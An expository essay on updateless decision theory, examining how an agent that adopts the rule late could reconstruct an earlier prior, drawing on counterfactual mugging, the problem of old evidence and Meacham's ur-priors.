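# Reconstructing an earlier prior to act on after learning

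## Why an agent might act on beliefs it no longer holds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The usual advice is that the agent should update its beliefs on everything it has observed, then take the action with the highest expected value by those beliefs. Updateless decision theory is a family of views that drops the updating step. An updateless agent picks the plan that looks best from a fixed set of earlier beliefs, and carries it out even if it has since learned something that makes the next move look like a mistake.

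An agent might act on beliefs it no longer holds because other agents sometimes respond to the plan they expect it to follow, well before it acts. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* retells a standard example, Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller with no cash will die in the desert unless a selfish driver takes them to the city. The driver is extremely good at predicting people, and he stops only for someone he expects to withdraw $10,000 on arrival and hand it over. Once the traveller is in the city, the driver can't make them pay, and paying is a pure loss. But if a traveller would refuse to pay for that reason, the driver usually predicts it and leaves them in the desert.

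Beliefs here are probabilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before it takes some piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is the set it has afterwards. The standard rule for getting from prior to posterior is conditioning. When the agent learns that E is true, its belief in any claim A becomes

new P(A) = old P(A and E) / old P(E).

Someone holding a face-down playing card gives the ace of spades a probability of 1/52. If they glimpse that the card is black, which had a probability of 1/2, the probability of the ace of spades rises to 1/26 and that of every red card drops to zero.

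A policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe. An ordinary agent that has observed o chooses the action with the highest expected value given o. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, then takes the action that policy assigns to o. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define this property, updatelessness, as not conditioning on what the agent has observed.

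### Counterfactual mugging

The two methods usually lead to the same action. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the standard case where they don't. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and a reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

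| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column weights each outcome by one half: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. So paying is the better policy ex ante, that is, before the agent learns how the coin landed. But once the agent has seen tails and conditioned on it, the probability of heads is zero and the expected value of paying becomes 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −100. By the agent's current beliefs, paying only loses money.

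Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world where another version of the agent collects $10,000.

The even odds matter less than they seem to. Let w be the prior weight on heads. Then the paying policy is worth

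10,000w − 100(1 − w) = 10,100w − 100,

and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is best when w is greater than 100/10,100, which is 1/101, or a little under 1%. A coin with a 98% bias towards tails would still leave paying ahead, by $102. More generally, if the agent pays c on tails and can win r on heads, the threshold is c/(c + r). An agent can therefore be quite sloppy about w and still get the same answer, as long as it doesn't use the w it has after seeing tails, which is zero.

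We still need to say where w should come from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks this about the two halves in Nesov's sum, and traces them to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. That answer is good enough for a coin because the odds are given in the puzzle, but they aren't given for most things an agent might know about its situation.

Even in the puzzle, the prior has to cover more than the coin. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. An updateless agent has to use the p it started with even after it meets Omega, because dismissing No-mega as irrelevant at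 that point would be an update.

### Is paying a mistake?

The main opposing principle is Guaranteed Payoffs, which MacAskill published in 2019. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each of its options will yield should take the one that yields the most. After tails, the agent is certain that refusing yields $0 and paying yields −$100, so by this principle it should refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reply in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the policy of acting on its updated beliefs, if that is best. An agent that conditions first can't always act as the policy-chooser would. So whenever the two differ, the policy-chooser does better.

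It does come out ahead ex ante, but an agent looking at a tails-up coin may not care about that. DiGiovanni makes this point about a related puzzle in *Against dynamic consistency*. The earlier self gains if a predictor expects the later self to stick to the plan, but the later self, by its own judgment, gains nothing by sticking to it. Soares and Fallenstein's argument gives someone who takes that view no reason to change their mind, since it measures success from the ex ante standpoint, which DiGiovanni declines to adopt.

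Carlsmith suspects that much of this dispute is about who gets to use the word "rational". Everyone agrees that it is better to be the type of person who pays the driver, and that an agent that can bind itself in advance should do so. Before the coin is tossed, the dispute does seem to be largely about the word. Once the agent has seen the coin, $100 depends on the answer, so the disagreement is practical.

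### The prior as an input

The first version of updateless decision theory was Wei Dai's blog post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which didn't yet use the name. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, it appeared on 13 August 2009, about five months after Nesov's puzzle. The agent in the post is a decision algorithm that is given a list of programs, each of which might be the world it lives in, and preferences about how those programs run. In the simple case, the preferences include a probability for each program. When the algorithm receives an input, it keeps these probabilities the same. It works out how the programs would run for each output it could give to that input, and gives the output with the best expected result.

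The agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's example, it predicts draws from an urn of five red and five white balls, with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to announce the share of red among the remaining balls, so the agent says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that conditioned on the draws would say the same. The two agents differ only when what an agent would do after one observation affects what it gets after another, as with Omega.

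Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole policies to Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. They also note a similar procedure from Meacham in 2010, which starts from the beliefs an agent would have with no evidence.

Dai's analysis of counterfactual mugging includes the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the statement of the AI's goal rather than deriving them from the theory. Dai has since grown less sure that the approach is on the right track. The choice of prior also comes up for a related theory in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory). Dai would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the prior were arbitrary. The reply is that the prior is subjective, since no prior does better than the others in every possible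 universe.

### Adopting the rule late

A machine's builders can choose its prior before it receives its first input, when it has learned nothing about its situation. People can't have their priors chosen this early, and neither can a late adopter, an agent that becomes updateless only after it has learned things that bear on the choice. A late adopter has three options for getting a prior.

The agent can choose its policy using the probabilities it has on the day it adopts the rule, and never revise that choice. Suppose it adopts the rule on Monday. If Omega tosses the coin on Tuesday, the frozen prior gives heads a probability of w = 1/2, and the agent pays on tails. If the agent already saw the coin land tails on Sunday, the frozen prior has w = 0, which is below the 1/101 threshold for paying, so the agent refuses. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023)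 describes an agent in the Sunday case as "born into" the problem, and concludes that this route is relatively unproblematic but can't justify being updateless about anything the agent already knew. Soares and Fallenstein find much the same for an agent that starts out judging actions only by what they cause. If it rewrites its own decision rule at time t, it does well in problems of this kind that begin after t, but still does badly in those that began earlier.

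In an intermediate case, Omega makes its prediction on Sunday, the agent adopts the rule on Monday, and it learns the result of the toss on Tuesday. According to *Disentangling four motivations*, whether the agent pays depends on how it judged actions before adopting the rule. If it judged them by what they cause, it refuses to pay, because adopting the rule on Monday can't have caused Sunday's prediction. If it judged them by what they are evidence for, it can still justify paying, because adopting the rule is evidence of what Omega predicted.

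Freezing present beliefs is easy and needs no guesswork, but it locks in whatever advantages the agent already knows it has. If an agent adopts the rule after learning that it is the stronger of two neighbours, it gains nothing from the policy "share if strong, and receive a share if weak", because it assigns zero probability to being the weak one.

The second option is to go back to beliefs the agent once held. What it believed is a matter of fact, which it can try to recall, but those beliefs are useful only if they bear on the current problem. Someone who had never heard of Omega last week had no policy for Omega, though their beliefs about coins may be enough to work one out. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai raises a similar choice about values, asking whether an agent whose values have changed with experience should freeze them as they are or rewind them to before the change.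 In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai says that freezing could be read as becoming updateless with respect to the prior one has at the time. Rewinding can undo more than the agent intended. Dai points out that an agent that rewinds its values to before its first observation is no longer selfish.

The third option is to build a prior that the agent may never have had. This reconstructed prior is meant to leave out what the agent has learned about its position and keep the rest. That looks trivial in counterfactual mugging. The prior keeps the rules, Omega's honesty and the fairness of the coin but leaves out the fact that the coin landed tails, so w is 1/2 again.

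Reconstructing an earlier prior looks harder when nobody supplies the odds. Carlsmith gives a version in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is even, Omega pays $1 million to an agent that would have paid on odd. The threshold for paying falls to a probability of 1/1,001 on "even", so almost any weight on "even" is enough. But an agent that knows the digit is odd also knows that "even" was never possible, and there is no coin toss to give it the earlier odds. *Disentangling four motivations* finds no compelling reason to give weight to an outcome already known to be impossible, and lists how to select priors as an open problem.

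A late adopter might pay Omega for other reasons, and *Disentangling four motivations* describes two that apply even to an agent born into the problem. The agent might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, or it might suspect that it is the simulation Omega is running to make the prediction. Neither motive requires a reconstructed prior, but both can fail. For example, the first gives no reason to pay in the digit-of-pi case unless the agent cares about impossible worlds. Whether anyone would reward an agent for adopting the rule late is a separate question.

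### Which standpoint?

Carlsmith accepts that burning money for certain is not a decisive objection to acting on a policy one would have chosen earlier. The bigger worry in *Can you control the past?* is that the instruction to do so doesn't make clear how far back the agent should rewind its beliefs. It could go back to just before the toss, to childhood, or to some point before birth when it was a soul waiting to find out who it would be. That soul would need beliefs of its own, and Carlsmith asks whether they would include basic logic. If the agent goes back to childhood, the child may have belonged to a religion the adult has rejected, and few people would want to bind themselves to the plans they would have made then. Giving the child better judgment means deciding what the improved child knows, and it still mustn't know what Omega did.

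There may also be no such moment to go back to, because the agent needs a standpoint from which it knows the rules of the game but not the result. In Nesov's story, it learned both at once when Omega spoke, so it never occupied the standpoint from which the 4,950 is calculated. Carlsmith thinks that in general nobody may ever have occupied such a standpoint, and asks what could count in favour of one over another.

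## Why present beliefs do not determine the earlier ones

Many different priors lead to the same posterior, so a late adopter can't work out its earlier beliefs from its present ones, even when it knows what it learned along the way, as it often does. It therefore can't avoid picking a standpoint by undoing the learning and using whatever beliefs are left.

### Running conditioning in reverse

Suppose an agent has learned E and now has the posterior Q, so Q(E) = 1. Take any number k that is above 0 and at most 1, and any probability distribution R that rules E out, so R(E) = 0. Mix the two to make a prior:

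P = kQ + (1 − k)R.

The agent now conditions P on E. The prior probability of E is k × 1 + (1 − k) × 0, which is k. For any claim A, R adds nothing to P(A and E), so P(A and E) = kQ(A). Dividing by P(E) gives kQ(A)/k = Q(A), so the agent ends up with Q whatever k and R were.

There are no other candidates. Any prior that gives E a positive probability k, and that leads to Q, is a mixture of its beliefs given E, which must be Q, and its beliefs given not-E, which are R. So the posterior leaves two things free. One is k, the prior probability of E. The other is R, the whole distribution over what would have been the case if E were false. (If k is 1, the agent was already certain of E and there is no R to find.)

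Counterfactual mugging shows how this affects a choice. If we no longer stipulate that Omega can certainly pay, an agent who sees that the coin landed tails might think there is an 80% chance that Omega has $10,000 to give away. All three priors in the table lead to that posterior.

| State | Posterior | Prior A | Prior B | Prior C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, Omega has the money | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.796 | 0.4 |
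| Tails, Omega doesn't | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.1 |
| Heads, Omega has the money | 0 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |
| Heads, Omega doesn't | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4975 |
| Value of the paying policy | −$100 | +$3,950 | −$59.50 | −$25 |

Under prior A, the coin is fair and independent of Omega's finances. Under prior B, the coin lands tails 99.5% of the time. Under prior C, the coin is fair, but Omega has probably bet its savings on tails, so heads would almost certainly have ruined it. An updateless agent pays under prior A and refuses under B and C.

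### What the choice depends on

Let r be the chance that Omega really pays if the coin lands heads. Paying is the better policy when

(1 − k) × r × 10,000 > k × 100.

If r is 1, this is the threshold from the original puzzle. If r is 0.1, heads needs a prior weight of about 9%. The posterior doesn't determine k or r. Setting r to 0.8, the agent's present probability that Omega has the money, assumes that Omega's finances didn't depend on the coin. That is a further assumption about the prior, and prior C violates it.

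The same is true of any choice between policies. The ex ante value of a policy is k times its expected value under Q, plus (1 − k) times its expected value under R. An ordinary agent compares policies under Q alone. If the policy that does better under Q also does better under R, it has the higher ex ante value for every k, so an updateless agent chooses it too. The two agents can disagree only when the other policy does better under R, and then the updateless agent's choice depends on k and on how much that policy gains under R. The posterior therefore lacks the information the agent needs in the cases where being updateless would change its choice.

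Many bargains are less lopsided than counterfactual mugging. In the case of the two neighbours, for example, the strong one might lose as much by sharing as the weak one gains. If k is the prior probability of being the strong one, and r is the chance that the other neighbour would have shared had it been the strong one, the sharing policy is better when (1 − k)r > k. When r is 0.9, k has to be below about 0.47, so a late adopter shares if it reconstructs k as 0.45 but keeps everything if it reconstructs k as 0.5.

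### How little a posterior rules out

So far the agent has been able to say what it learned, but often it can't. Jeffrey discusses someone who hears a recording of Shakespeare, knowing that the reader is either Olivier or Gielgud. Hearing the voice raises their probability for Gielgud from about 0.5 to about 0.9, but they couldn't write down a sentence that describes what they heard in it that caused the change.

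Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, showed when a shift like this could have come from conditioning, even on something the agent has no words for. This is possible if and only if there is some constant B such that no state's posterior probability is more than B times its prior probability. Their proof splits the prior into 1/B of the posterior plus a remainder, which is the mixture formula again with 1/B as k. Here, though, the remainder can include states that the agent still thinks possible.

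When there are finitely many states, the condition only requires that everything the agent now thinks possible had some positive prior probability, as Huttegger (2024) points out in *Superconditioning*. Someone who is now 80% confident that Omega has the money could have started at 10%, if they then learned something that had a prior probability of one in eight and was strong evidence that Omega has the money. So once the agent can't say what it learned, its present beliefs don't determine even the relative prior probabilities of the states it still considers possible.

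With infinitely many states, the condition rules out more. In Diaconis and Zabell's example, conditioning can turn any geometric distribution over the whole numbers into any Poisson distribution. The reverse is impossible because Poisson probabilities shrink much faster as the numbers get large, so no constant B is big enough.

Huttegger extends the result to an agent that could have ended up with any of several posteriors. Conditioning can account for all of them only if the prior is their weighted average, with each weight equal to the prior probability of the evidence that would have led to that posterior. This can narrow down what the prior was. Suppose an agent knows that by Monday it would have given some claim a probability of either 20% or 60%. Then its prior was somewhere between the two. If it also knows that by Friday its probability would have been either 50% or 90%, the prior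 must have been between 50% and 60%. If Friday's probabilities were instead 70% and 90%, no single prior would fit both days. Whatever it learned, the agent would then consider a 65-cent bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true to be a bad deal on Monday and a good one on Friday.

To use this, however, the agent must know which beliefs it would have formed from evidence it never got, and these make up most of R. Even knowing all of R may not be enough to determine k. In the original mugging, for example, the agent could have become certain of heads or certain of tails, and every possible bias of the coin is a weighted average of those two beliefs.

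Passing Huttegger's test doesn't show that a reconstructed prior is right, either. Huttegger treats the test as a necessary condition for rational learning and gives an example of a bad shift that passes it. The agent ends up in one of two belief states, and in each it is 90% confident that it is in the other. The agent is badly wrong about itself in both states, yet a prior that averages the two is easy to find.

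### What can restore a prior

The lost information has to come from somewhere other than the posterior, most simply from a record. An agent that wrote down all its probabilities before learning E can look them up. A note that it once thought E was 50% likely isn't enough, because it gives k but not R.

Someone without a record of their earlier belief can sometimes work it out from a known chance. Meacham describes a person who sees a fair coin land heads and later forgets the result in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. Their probability for heads should plausibly go back to about 0.5, and they don't need to remember having held that belief because they know the coin is fair. In Nesov's puzzle, k comes from the fairness of the coin and r comes from Omega's honest statement of the rules.

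An agent can also undo an update that stopped short of certainty. Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence of this kind. Let E1, E2 and so on be a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If the evidence changes how likely each of them is, and changes nothing about what the agent believes given each one, then

new P(A) = the sum over i of old P(A given Ei) × new P(Ei).

The formula requires P(A given Ei) to be the same before and after learning. This condition is symmetrical, so the agent can swap "old" and "new" in the formula and apply it in reverse.

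Diaconis and Zabell give an example in which four defendants, a, b, c and d, are equally likely to be the thief. Evidence then makes it 80% likely that the thief is left-handed, and only a and b are left-handed. Their probabilities rise to 0.4 each, and those of c and d fall to 0.1 each. Someone who noted that the thief was initially 50% likely to be left-handed can recover the earlier probabilities. The two suspects in each pair are still equally likely, so splitting 0.5 evenly between them returns all four to 0.25.

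If the evidence had been conclusive, a and b would now be at 0.5 and c and d at zero. The same note would still show that c and d had totalled 0.5, but not how it was split between them. They might have been at 0.25 each, or at 0.49 and 0.01. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, shows that ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule that puts a weight of 1 on E and 0 on not-E. Multiplying by 0 erases the ratio between c and d.

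It's more convenient to store the strength of each update as the factor by which it changed the odds. In the example, the odds of a left-handed thief went from 1:1 to 4:1, so the factor is 4, and dividing the present odds by 4 undoes the update. An agent with a list of these factors can divide them out in any order. If it kept only the probabilities from before each update, it should undo the latest update first, because the order of Jeffrey updates generally matters, as Diaconis and Zabell show.

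Nobody is perfectly certain which way up a coin is, so an agent that is 99.9% sure of tails (E) still has well-defined beliefs given heads (not-E). But these are probably not the beliefs given heads that it had before the toss. If the coin looks like tails and is really heads, the agent may well be the victim of a trick, and a trickster is less likely to pay out $10,000. The evidence has changed what the agent believes given heads, which violates the condition for Jeffrey's rule, so calculating r from its present beliefs given heads would make r too low.

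### Facts with no known chance

These methods tend to fail for facts like an agent's own power or values. A strong neighbour could set k at 1/2 because there are two neighbours, or at 1/50 because one household in fifty in the district is as strong as it is. Neither figure is a known chance, because the neighbour's strength didn't come from a fair coin toss. R is even harder to set, because it has to cover what the agent would have been like if it were weak and how everyone else would have treated it, and there is no Omega to announce the rules.

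Records are unlikely to help much, because people usually learn how much power they have in small steps over many years and don't write down the odds at each one. There may also have been no earlier odds to record. Meacham points out that, on several accounts of evidence, an agent can come into existence already having evidence, in which case it has no earlier beliefs to return to. An agent's knowledge of its most basic values could easily be like this, since it may never have assigned a probability to having different ones.

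The agent could try to make up a prior now by imagining that it doesn't know E. Diaconis and Zabell call a related procedure retrospective conditioning, in which one sets the new information aside, works out probabilities as if it had never arrived, and then conditions on it. They warn that this can be extremely difficult psychologically and is no simpler in principle than working out the new probabilities from scratch. A late adopter also can't use its present beliefs to check k and the weights outside E, which are the parts of the prior it needs. The relative weights it comes up with inside E should just match those beliefs.

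### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this difficulty for decades. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 seconds of arc per century, that astronomers had known about for over fifty years and Newtonian physics couldn't explain. Physicists took the drift as strong evidence for the theory. But as Glymour (1980) argued in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, the usual Bayesian account seems to imply that it was no evidence at all. On that account, evidence e supports a theory T if conditioning on e raises the probability of T. If e is already known, its probability is already 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

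Measuring how much e supports T requires a prior in which e was still uncertain, so the result again depends on k, the prior probability of e. When T entails e, conditioning on e multiplies the probability of T by 1/k. Learning of the drift would have doubled the probability of relativity if the drift's prior probability was 1/2, and multiplied it by 100 if that prior was 1/100. Physicists' beliefs after they learned of the drift are compatible with both values.

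Glymour contrasts Mercury's drift with a coin that has already landed, where there is an obvious earlier probability to use. Belief in the drift built up over decades, so there is no single date when physicists went from not knowing about it to knowing. Leverrier calculated it in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly could have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Doolittle got nearly the same value as Newcomb by a different method. Glymour also asks how far back a physicist should go in such cases, and why they should stop there, much as Carlsmith later asked about updateless agents.

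Glymour does construct a procedure for stepping back. Choose a number H for how strongly one would have believed e in the relevant period, then use Jeffrey's rule to set

P′(S) = H × P(S given e) + (1 − H) × P(S given not-e)

for every claim S. This is the mixture formula, with H as k and the beliefs given not-e as R. It keeps the probabilities consistent with each other, but someone still has to supply H. And if e is completely certain, the beliefs given not-e are undefined, so someone has to supply those too.

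### What one would have believed without the evidence

In the 1980s, Colin Howson proposed filling the gap with the beliefs the agent would have if it didn't know E. This works well when E is a run of coin tosses and the hypothesis is about the coin's bias, because the hypothesis itself gives the results a definite probability even if the agent doesn't know them.

In other cases, it's often unclear which beliefs to remove. Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) discusses several difficulties, including one that Chihara raised in 1987. If an agent's beliefs include everything that follows from them, deleting E alone doesn't work, because other beliefs still imply it. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that forgets how the coin landed but remembers Omega's request can work out the result, so it has to forget the request as well. This is harder outside a puzzle.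 A ruler who tries to set aside the fact that they are powerful also has to set aside the palace, the guards and most of their working day, which taught them much of what they know about how power works. They then have to decide how much of that knowledge to keep, and different answers give different priors. Sprenger concludes that the function Howson needs is "rather indefinite", even when everyone agrees that the evidence supports the theory. Meacham also finds it underdetermined, since there are several ways to work out what the agent would have believed.

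Maher (1996) notes that a defender of Howson doesn't always need an exact function. The defender can say that E supports a theory if it does so under every reasonable candidate, and can accept, as Howson did, that there is sometimes no definite answer when the candidates differ. The same reply works for a late adopter in the original mugging, because almost any value of k makes paying the better choice. It doesn't help the strong neighbour, whose candidates for k fall on both sides of 0.47 and who still has to choose whether to share.

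Maher thinks the proposal has a worse problem, and gives the example of Schreiber, a popular novelist who takes the popularity of his books as a sign that they are important. Unpopular novelists tend to believe that the public has terrible taste, and Schreiber admits that he would believe this too if he didn't know his books were successful. Given the beliefs he would have had, popularity is not evidence of importance, even though he now thinks those beliefs would have been irrational. A late adopter can have the same problem, because the beliefs it would have had in ignorance may include mistakes that it has since corrected. If it corrects them in the reconstruction, it is no longer just reporting what it would have believed.

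Pregel (2023) raises a different objection to Sprenger's own solution. Einstein became more confident in relativity while knowing about Mercury's orbit, so a calculation that removes this knowledge can't explain the increase. The objection matters less here because a late adopter wants a prior for choosing policies, not an explanation of how it once changed its mind.

Howson eventually gave up the proposal. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), he accepts that some evidence is too entangled with other knowledge to extract. He adds that the proposal is incoherent for anyone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, because such a person must give probability 1 to what they already know. A late adopter can avoid the second objection by admitting that its reconstructed prior isn't what it believes, but then it needs a reason other than belief to use that prior.

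Howson instead treats probability as a relation between a claim and a stated body of information, regardless of what anyone knows. Mercury's drift can then have a probability below 1 relative to the rest of the physics of 1915. Howson gives this probability as p + ε(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of relativity and ε is the very small probability of the drift under the older theory. This is the missing k, but it depends on p, and Howson thinks a single number for p would be too precise. He can leave p vague because the evidence favored relativity so strongly that almost any reasonable value leads to the same conclusion.

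## Ur-priors: acting on the beliefs one would have with no evidence

An ur-prior is the set of probabilities an agent had, or ought to have, with no evidence at all, whereas Howson's probabilities set aside only one fact and keep a stated body of other information. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposed a decision rule that starts from an agent's initial beliefs, and suggested reading those beliefs as the agent's ur-prior. The rule closely resembles updateless decision theory, and an agent that adopts the rule late can apply one version of it without knowing what its earlier beliefs were.

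### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule is a response to a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave Eden and loses 10. Taking or refusing any single piece can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she is better off accepting each one. She therefore eats the whole apple, gaining 1 from the pieces and losing 10 by having to leave Eden.

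If Eve could bind herself in advance, she would take a finite number of pieces and stop. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that there is nothing wrong with how Eve decides, and that she just lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham thinks this doesn't address the original puzzle, in which Eve can't bind herself but some decision rules would still allow her to stay in Eden. One such rule, which Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, is to do whatever one would have wanted to bind oneself to do.

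The rule compares comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its current utilities (how much it values each outcome) and the acts available to it. So a comprehensive strategy is a policy that covers everything. Its cohesive expected utility is

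CoEU(CS) = the sum over i of ic(wi : CS) × iu(wi).

Each wi is a complete way the world might be, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The term ic(wi : CS) is the initial probability of wi, assuming the agent follows the strategy CS. Meacham leaves open whether to judge a strategy by what it causes or by what it is evidence for. Either way, the agent finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to the current problem.

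For Eve, taking the first n pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/2^n, while taking them all is worth −9. No finite number is best, because one more piece always adds a little value. Meacham therefore lets her pick any strategy whose value is close enough to 1. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose initial credence in heads was 1/2 calculates an expected value of $4,950 for the paying policy, so it pays. Its current beliefs can still affect what it does, because a strategy can assign different acts to different beliefs, but they don't affect which strategy is best.

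The rule has some odd results. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so by this rule she should go, even though she will probably drink.

### Averaging over candidate priors

An agent that doesn't know its initial credences can't use this formula. Meacham's second version replaces the initial utilities with the current ones, and averages over what the agent now believes its initial credences might have been:

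CoEU2(CS) = the sum over i of cr(ici) × [the sum over j of ici(wj : CS) × u(wj)].

Here cr and u are the agent's current credences and utilities, and each ici is a candidate for its initial credences. Meacham introduced this version to show that a rule can rely entirely on the agent's current state and still keep Eve out of trouble. It also gives a late adopter an explicit procedure. The agent lists the priors it might have had, evaluates each policy under each one, and weights the results by its current confidence in each candidate.

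Suppose an agent has seen Omega's coin land tails and is unsure whether w, the prior weight on heads, was 0.5 or 0.001. The policy of paying was worth $4,950 if w was 0.5 and −$89.90 if it was 0.001. Whether to pay then depends on how confident the agent is in each value.

| Present confidence that w was 0.5 | Average w | Value of the paying policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.006 | −$39.50 | Refuse |
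| 10% | about 0.051 | +$414.09 | Pay |

The average must still reach 1/101, which it does when the agent is about 1.8% confident in the fair-coin candidate. So an agent can still pay even if it is nearly sure it started out expecting tails.

Averaging also gives an answer for the strong neighbour, which couldn't decide whether its prior probability of being strong, k, was 0.45 or 0.5. If r is still 0.9 and the amount the strong one would give away is set to 1, the sharing policy is worth 0.045 if k is 0.45 and −0.05 if k is 0.5. The neighbour shares if it is more than about 53% confident that k is 0.45.

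None of this recovers the information that conditioning erased. Instead of determining what k and R were, the agent weights each possible k and R by its current confidence in them. What the agent has learned can therefore influence the result again through those weights.

Suppose before the toss the agent was 3% confident in the fair-coin candidate and 97% confident in the other. The average w was about 0.016, so paying was the better policy. Then the coin lands tails. An agent that assumes its initial beliefs were a good guide to the coin will treat this as evidence that those beliefs favoured tails. Its confidence in the fair-coin candidate falls to about 1.5%, the average w falls to about 0.009, and it refuses to pay. The agent has followed Meacham's formula correctly, but it has let the result of the toss affect whether it pays, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid.

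Whether tails should count as evidence about the initial credences depends on what those credences are. If they are beliefs the agent held on some past date, the result of a later toss has no obvious bearing on them. The same goes if they are the beliefs the agent ought to have had with no evidence, because what one ought to believe before seeing a coin doesn't depend on how it lands.

### What the initial credences could be

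Meacham considers reading "initial credences" as the first credences the agent ever had, as the ur-prior it ought to have with no evidence, or as the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. In a later paper on ur-priors, Meacham discusses these readings in more detail and adds others.

An agent's first actual credences are at least a historical fact, but Meacham finds it arbitrary to use them as ur-priors rather than, for example, the agent's last credences. Few people could say what their first credences were, and a newborn probably has no credences about Omega. Some possible agents have no first credences. Meacham's examples are immortals who have always existed and agents who came into existence over a stretch of time with no first moment.

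First credences also don't help an agent that starts out with evidence, such as Meacham's robot, which has evidence in its memory when it first turns on. If that evidence is that Omega's coin landed tails, the robot's first credence in heads is zero, so going back to its first credences gives it no reason to pay.

The same thing happens in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Meacham takes from Gibbard and Harper. A predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and puts $1,000 in a second box regardless. Both boxes are transparent. An agent that judges acts by what they are evidence for, and that can bind itself before it sees the boxes, binds itself to taking only the first box and gets the million. But if its initial credences already include the contents of the boxes, it never expects to do better by taking only the first, so it takes both and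 ends up with $1,000.

On a functional reading, an ur-prior is any function that, when conditioned on the agent's evidence at each time, yields the agent's credences at that time. If the agent lacked the evidence at some time, its credences at that time can determine which probabilities the ur-prior assigns. For example, Meacham describes a subject who always knew E until amnesia wiped out all her evidence, after which her credence in E was 0.5. Any function that fits her whole history must give E a prior probability of 0.5.

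But if an agent has always known E and never forgets it, its history doesn't determine the prior probability of E any more than the mixture formula does. The functional reading therefore helps only with facts the agent once didn't know, and only if it can remember what it believed then.

Meacham's remaining option is to identify the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards. These are features of its present state of mind that determine how it responds to evidence, and there are several ways to spell them out:

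- the credences the agent is disposed to adopt given each body of evidence
- the credences it believes it ought to adopt
- the credences it intends to adopt
- some mixture of these, or a basic attitude that nothing else explains.

A late adopter has a better chance of finding these, because they are facts about how it thinks now. It could ask itself what someone with no evidence ought to believe about a coin. Meacham suggests that an agent that is unsure should average the candidates, weighted by its confidence in each. An agent that is 10% confident that it ought to start at 0.5, and 90% confident that it ought to start at 0.001, gets the same 0.051 as in the table.

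Meacham favours a version of this reading as an account of how to update beliefs, partly because standards can change. Someone who comes to care more about simplicity can reasonably become more confident in simple theories without new evidence. This flexibility is a problem for an updateless agent. If its standards put w at 0.051 on Monday and at 0.006 on Friday, it pays on Monday and refuses on Friday. Meacham's account includes no rule for how standards should change. Standards may also depend on the agent's past. For example, a neighbour who has been strong for forty years might find it natural to assume that most people are strong.

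### Correcting the initial credences

Each of these readings comes in two forms, which Meacham calls bare and loaded. A bare ur-prior is whatever the agent's first credences, history or standards supply. A loaded ur-prior must satisfy further norms of rationality, such as the Principal Principle, which requires an agent's credence in an outcome to match the chance the agent thinks the outcome has.

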